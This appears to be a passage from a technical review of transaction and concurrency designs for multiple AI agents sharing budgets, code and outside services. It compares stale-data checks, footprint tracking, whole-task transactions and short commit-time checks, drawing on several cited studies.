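Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, propose that outside services make writes tentative until the caller confirms them, or provide a compensation. They also want services to accept conditions such as "only if this hasn't changed since I read it", and to state which operations are reversible. A service that holds tentative writes for agents would need a time limit, since an agent may take hours to confirm and others may want the same item, such as a seat.

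### Does the whole task need to be serializable?

A spending cap can hold even if the agents' tasks don't match any serial order. Suppose agents A and B both read that $100 is left, and then reason for several minutes. A reserves $30 and buys something. B, still assuming $100 is left, reserves $60 and buys the more expensive of two suitable items. B might have picked the cheaper one if it had known about A's purchase, so the two tasks may not match any serial order. The total is still $90, which is within the limit. If B had asked for $80, the ledger would have rejected the request because only $70 was left.

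The ledger's atomic reservation protects the cap regardless of what the agents read or decided beforehand, so the rest of the task can run without locks. Serializability would give B more accurate information, but enforcing the cap doesn't require it.

Refusing an action whenever the data has changed can also be wasteful. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* with 16 operations, such as restarting a job or granting someone a role. Just before each action, a second program changed the data. Some changes made the action unsafe, while others were harmless, such as an update to an audit record. The table covers 1,600 harmless cases for each kind of check.

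| What the check required | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all has changed | 100% |
| The record has the same version as before | 80% |
| The conditions for this action still hold | 0% |

None of the three checks let an unsafe action through when the danger involved a condition the researchers had declared. But the check on conditions missed all five extra hazards outside its declared conditions. It is therefore the best choice for a cap, where one sentence states the whole condition, but riskier where nobody can list everything that matters.

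The version check also needs a reliable version number. When the model supplied the number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because the model sometimes gave a different number from the one it had seen. No decisions led to unsafe writes when the harness recorded the number.

#### Conditions across many objects

A condition that involves many objects is harder to reduce to one final check. Mraz and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a field after seeing that no code uses it, while another agent sees the field and writes code that uses it. The agents edit different files, so their changes merge without a conflict, but the program is broken.

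Careful design can sometimes turn such a condition into a single check. In the canary example, A could ban the bad image and then look for programs that use it. The cluster would have to check the ban and create each program in a single atomic step. A would then find B's canary if it was created before the ban, and the cluster would refuse to create it after the ban. But somebody has to foresee the problem to design this check, whereas serializability also protects conditions that nobody foresaw.

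Mraz and colleagues nevertheless argue that full serializability doesn't suit long tasks in which agents start other agents. They propose recording each task's footprint, meaning everything it reads and writes in its own context, in the orchestrator and in outside systems. The orchestrator then puts two tasks in order only if one writes something that the other reads or writes.

In a test on a change to Django, a widely used web framework, running the subtasks in parallel saved about 40% of the time but broke the code. The planner was then given the failed plan and asked to find the dependencies it had missed. The repaired plan worked and was still 1.23 times as fast as running everything in sequence. This result covers only one task, and the planner had already seen the first attempt fail, whereas an agent's footprint is usually unknown until it has done the work.

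### Where the transaction should begin and end

A long transaction is more likely to conflict with another one and wastes more work when it fails, but splitting a task into short transactions leaves more gaps in which a fact can change after the agent has read it.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole delegated task as one transaction. The system keeps local changes in a separate copy and queues outside actions, then checks the entire task before releasing anything. This lets it catch problems that no single call reveals, such as an agent that reads a password in a log and later includes it in a message. In tests, it stopped all 45 risky tasks, compared with 14 for checks modelled on existing defences. The tests didn't measure races between agents, and the design would not suit tasks that need an outside reply halfway through very well.

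*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) uses a smaller unit, a single cycle in which an agent explores, acts and validates the result. If validation fails, the agent discards only that cycle and tries again.

He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, leave the model's reasoning outside the database transaction altogether. A trusted component records everything the agent reads. The agent then reasons without holding any locks, and a short commit step locks the relevant data and checks it before acting. There are two versions of this check:

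- *Strict.* Every input and policy the agent used must be unchanged. He and Yu call this guarantee cognitive serializability.
- *Compatible.* Inputs may have changed, but a rule written in advance must accept the action under all the current values together.

The word "together" matters in the compatible version. Suppose an agent wants to spend $60 when the team has spent $20 of a $100 cap. While it reasons, spending rises to $40 and a manager lowers the cap to $80. With only the first change, the new total would be $100, which the old cap allows. With only the second, it would be $80, which the new cap allows. With both, it would be $100 against a cap of $80. A system that checked each change separately could approve the purchase. (He and Yu's own example has $45 in place of $40, which would already exceed the old cap.)

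The prototype stopped every fault in 28 test cases and added about 3 milliseconds per commit. The strict version would still make an agent start again after a harmless change, which could happen often to agents that read a wide range of data. Both versions also need outside services to keep their answers fixed until the commit is complete, which few shops would agree to do.

| Proposal | What counts as one transaction | When outside actions happen |
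|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The whole task | After a check of the whole task |
| Lyu and colleagues | The whole task, with repairs along the way | Immediately if reversible, otherwise after earlier-ranked agents finish |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Usually one phase of reading, planning and acting | Immediately if reversible, otherwise on commit |
| He and Yu | A short commit after the reasoning | After the commit step has checked every input |

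For a shared budget, a short commit step is enough, and other agents wait milliseconds instead of minutes. A transaction that lasts the whole task is more useful when agents edit the same code or cluster, where many conditions are unwritten and most actions are reversible.

Changes that no database records can also affect long tasks. *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* (Mozafari, 2026) describes an agent that gathers evidence about a supplier and then pauses for a person's approval. During the pause, the company issues a stricter policy and changes what a risk score means. The agent then resumes and combines its old findings with new ones. Every call succeeds, but the report mixes findings made under two sets of rules. Mozafari found code that could allow this in 4 of 54 popular projects that save and resume agents' work.

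Mozafari's remedy is to record which versions of prompts, policies and tools a task has used, and to refuse combinations that don't belong together. This could be wrong for a spending policy if the remedy keeps the agent on the version it started with. If a manager lowers the cap from $100 to $80 during the pause, the payment has to meet the new cap, whichever version the agent read.
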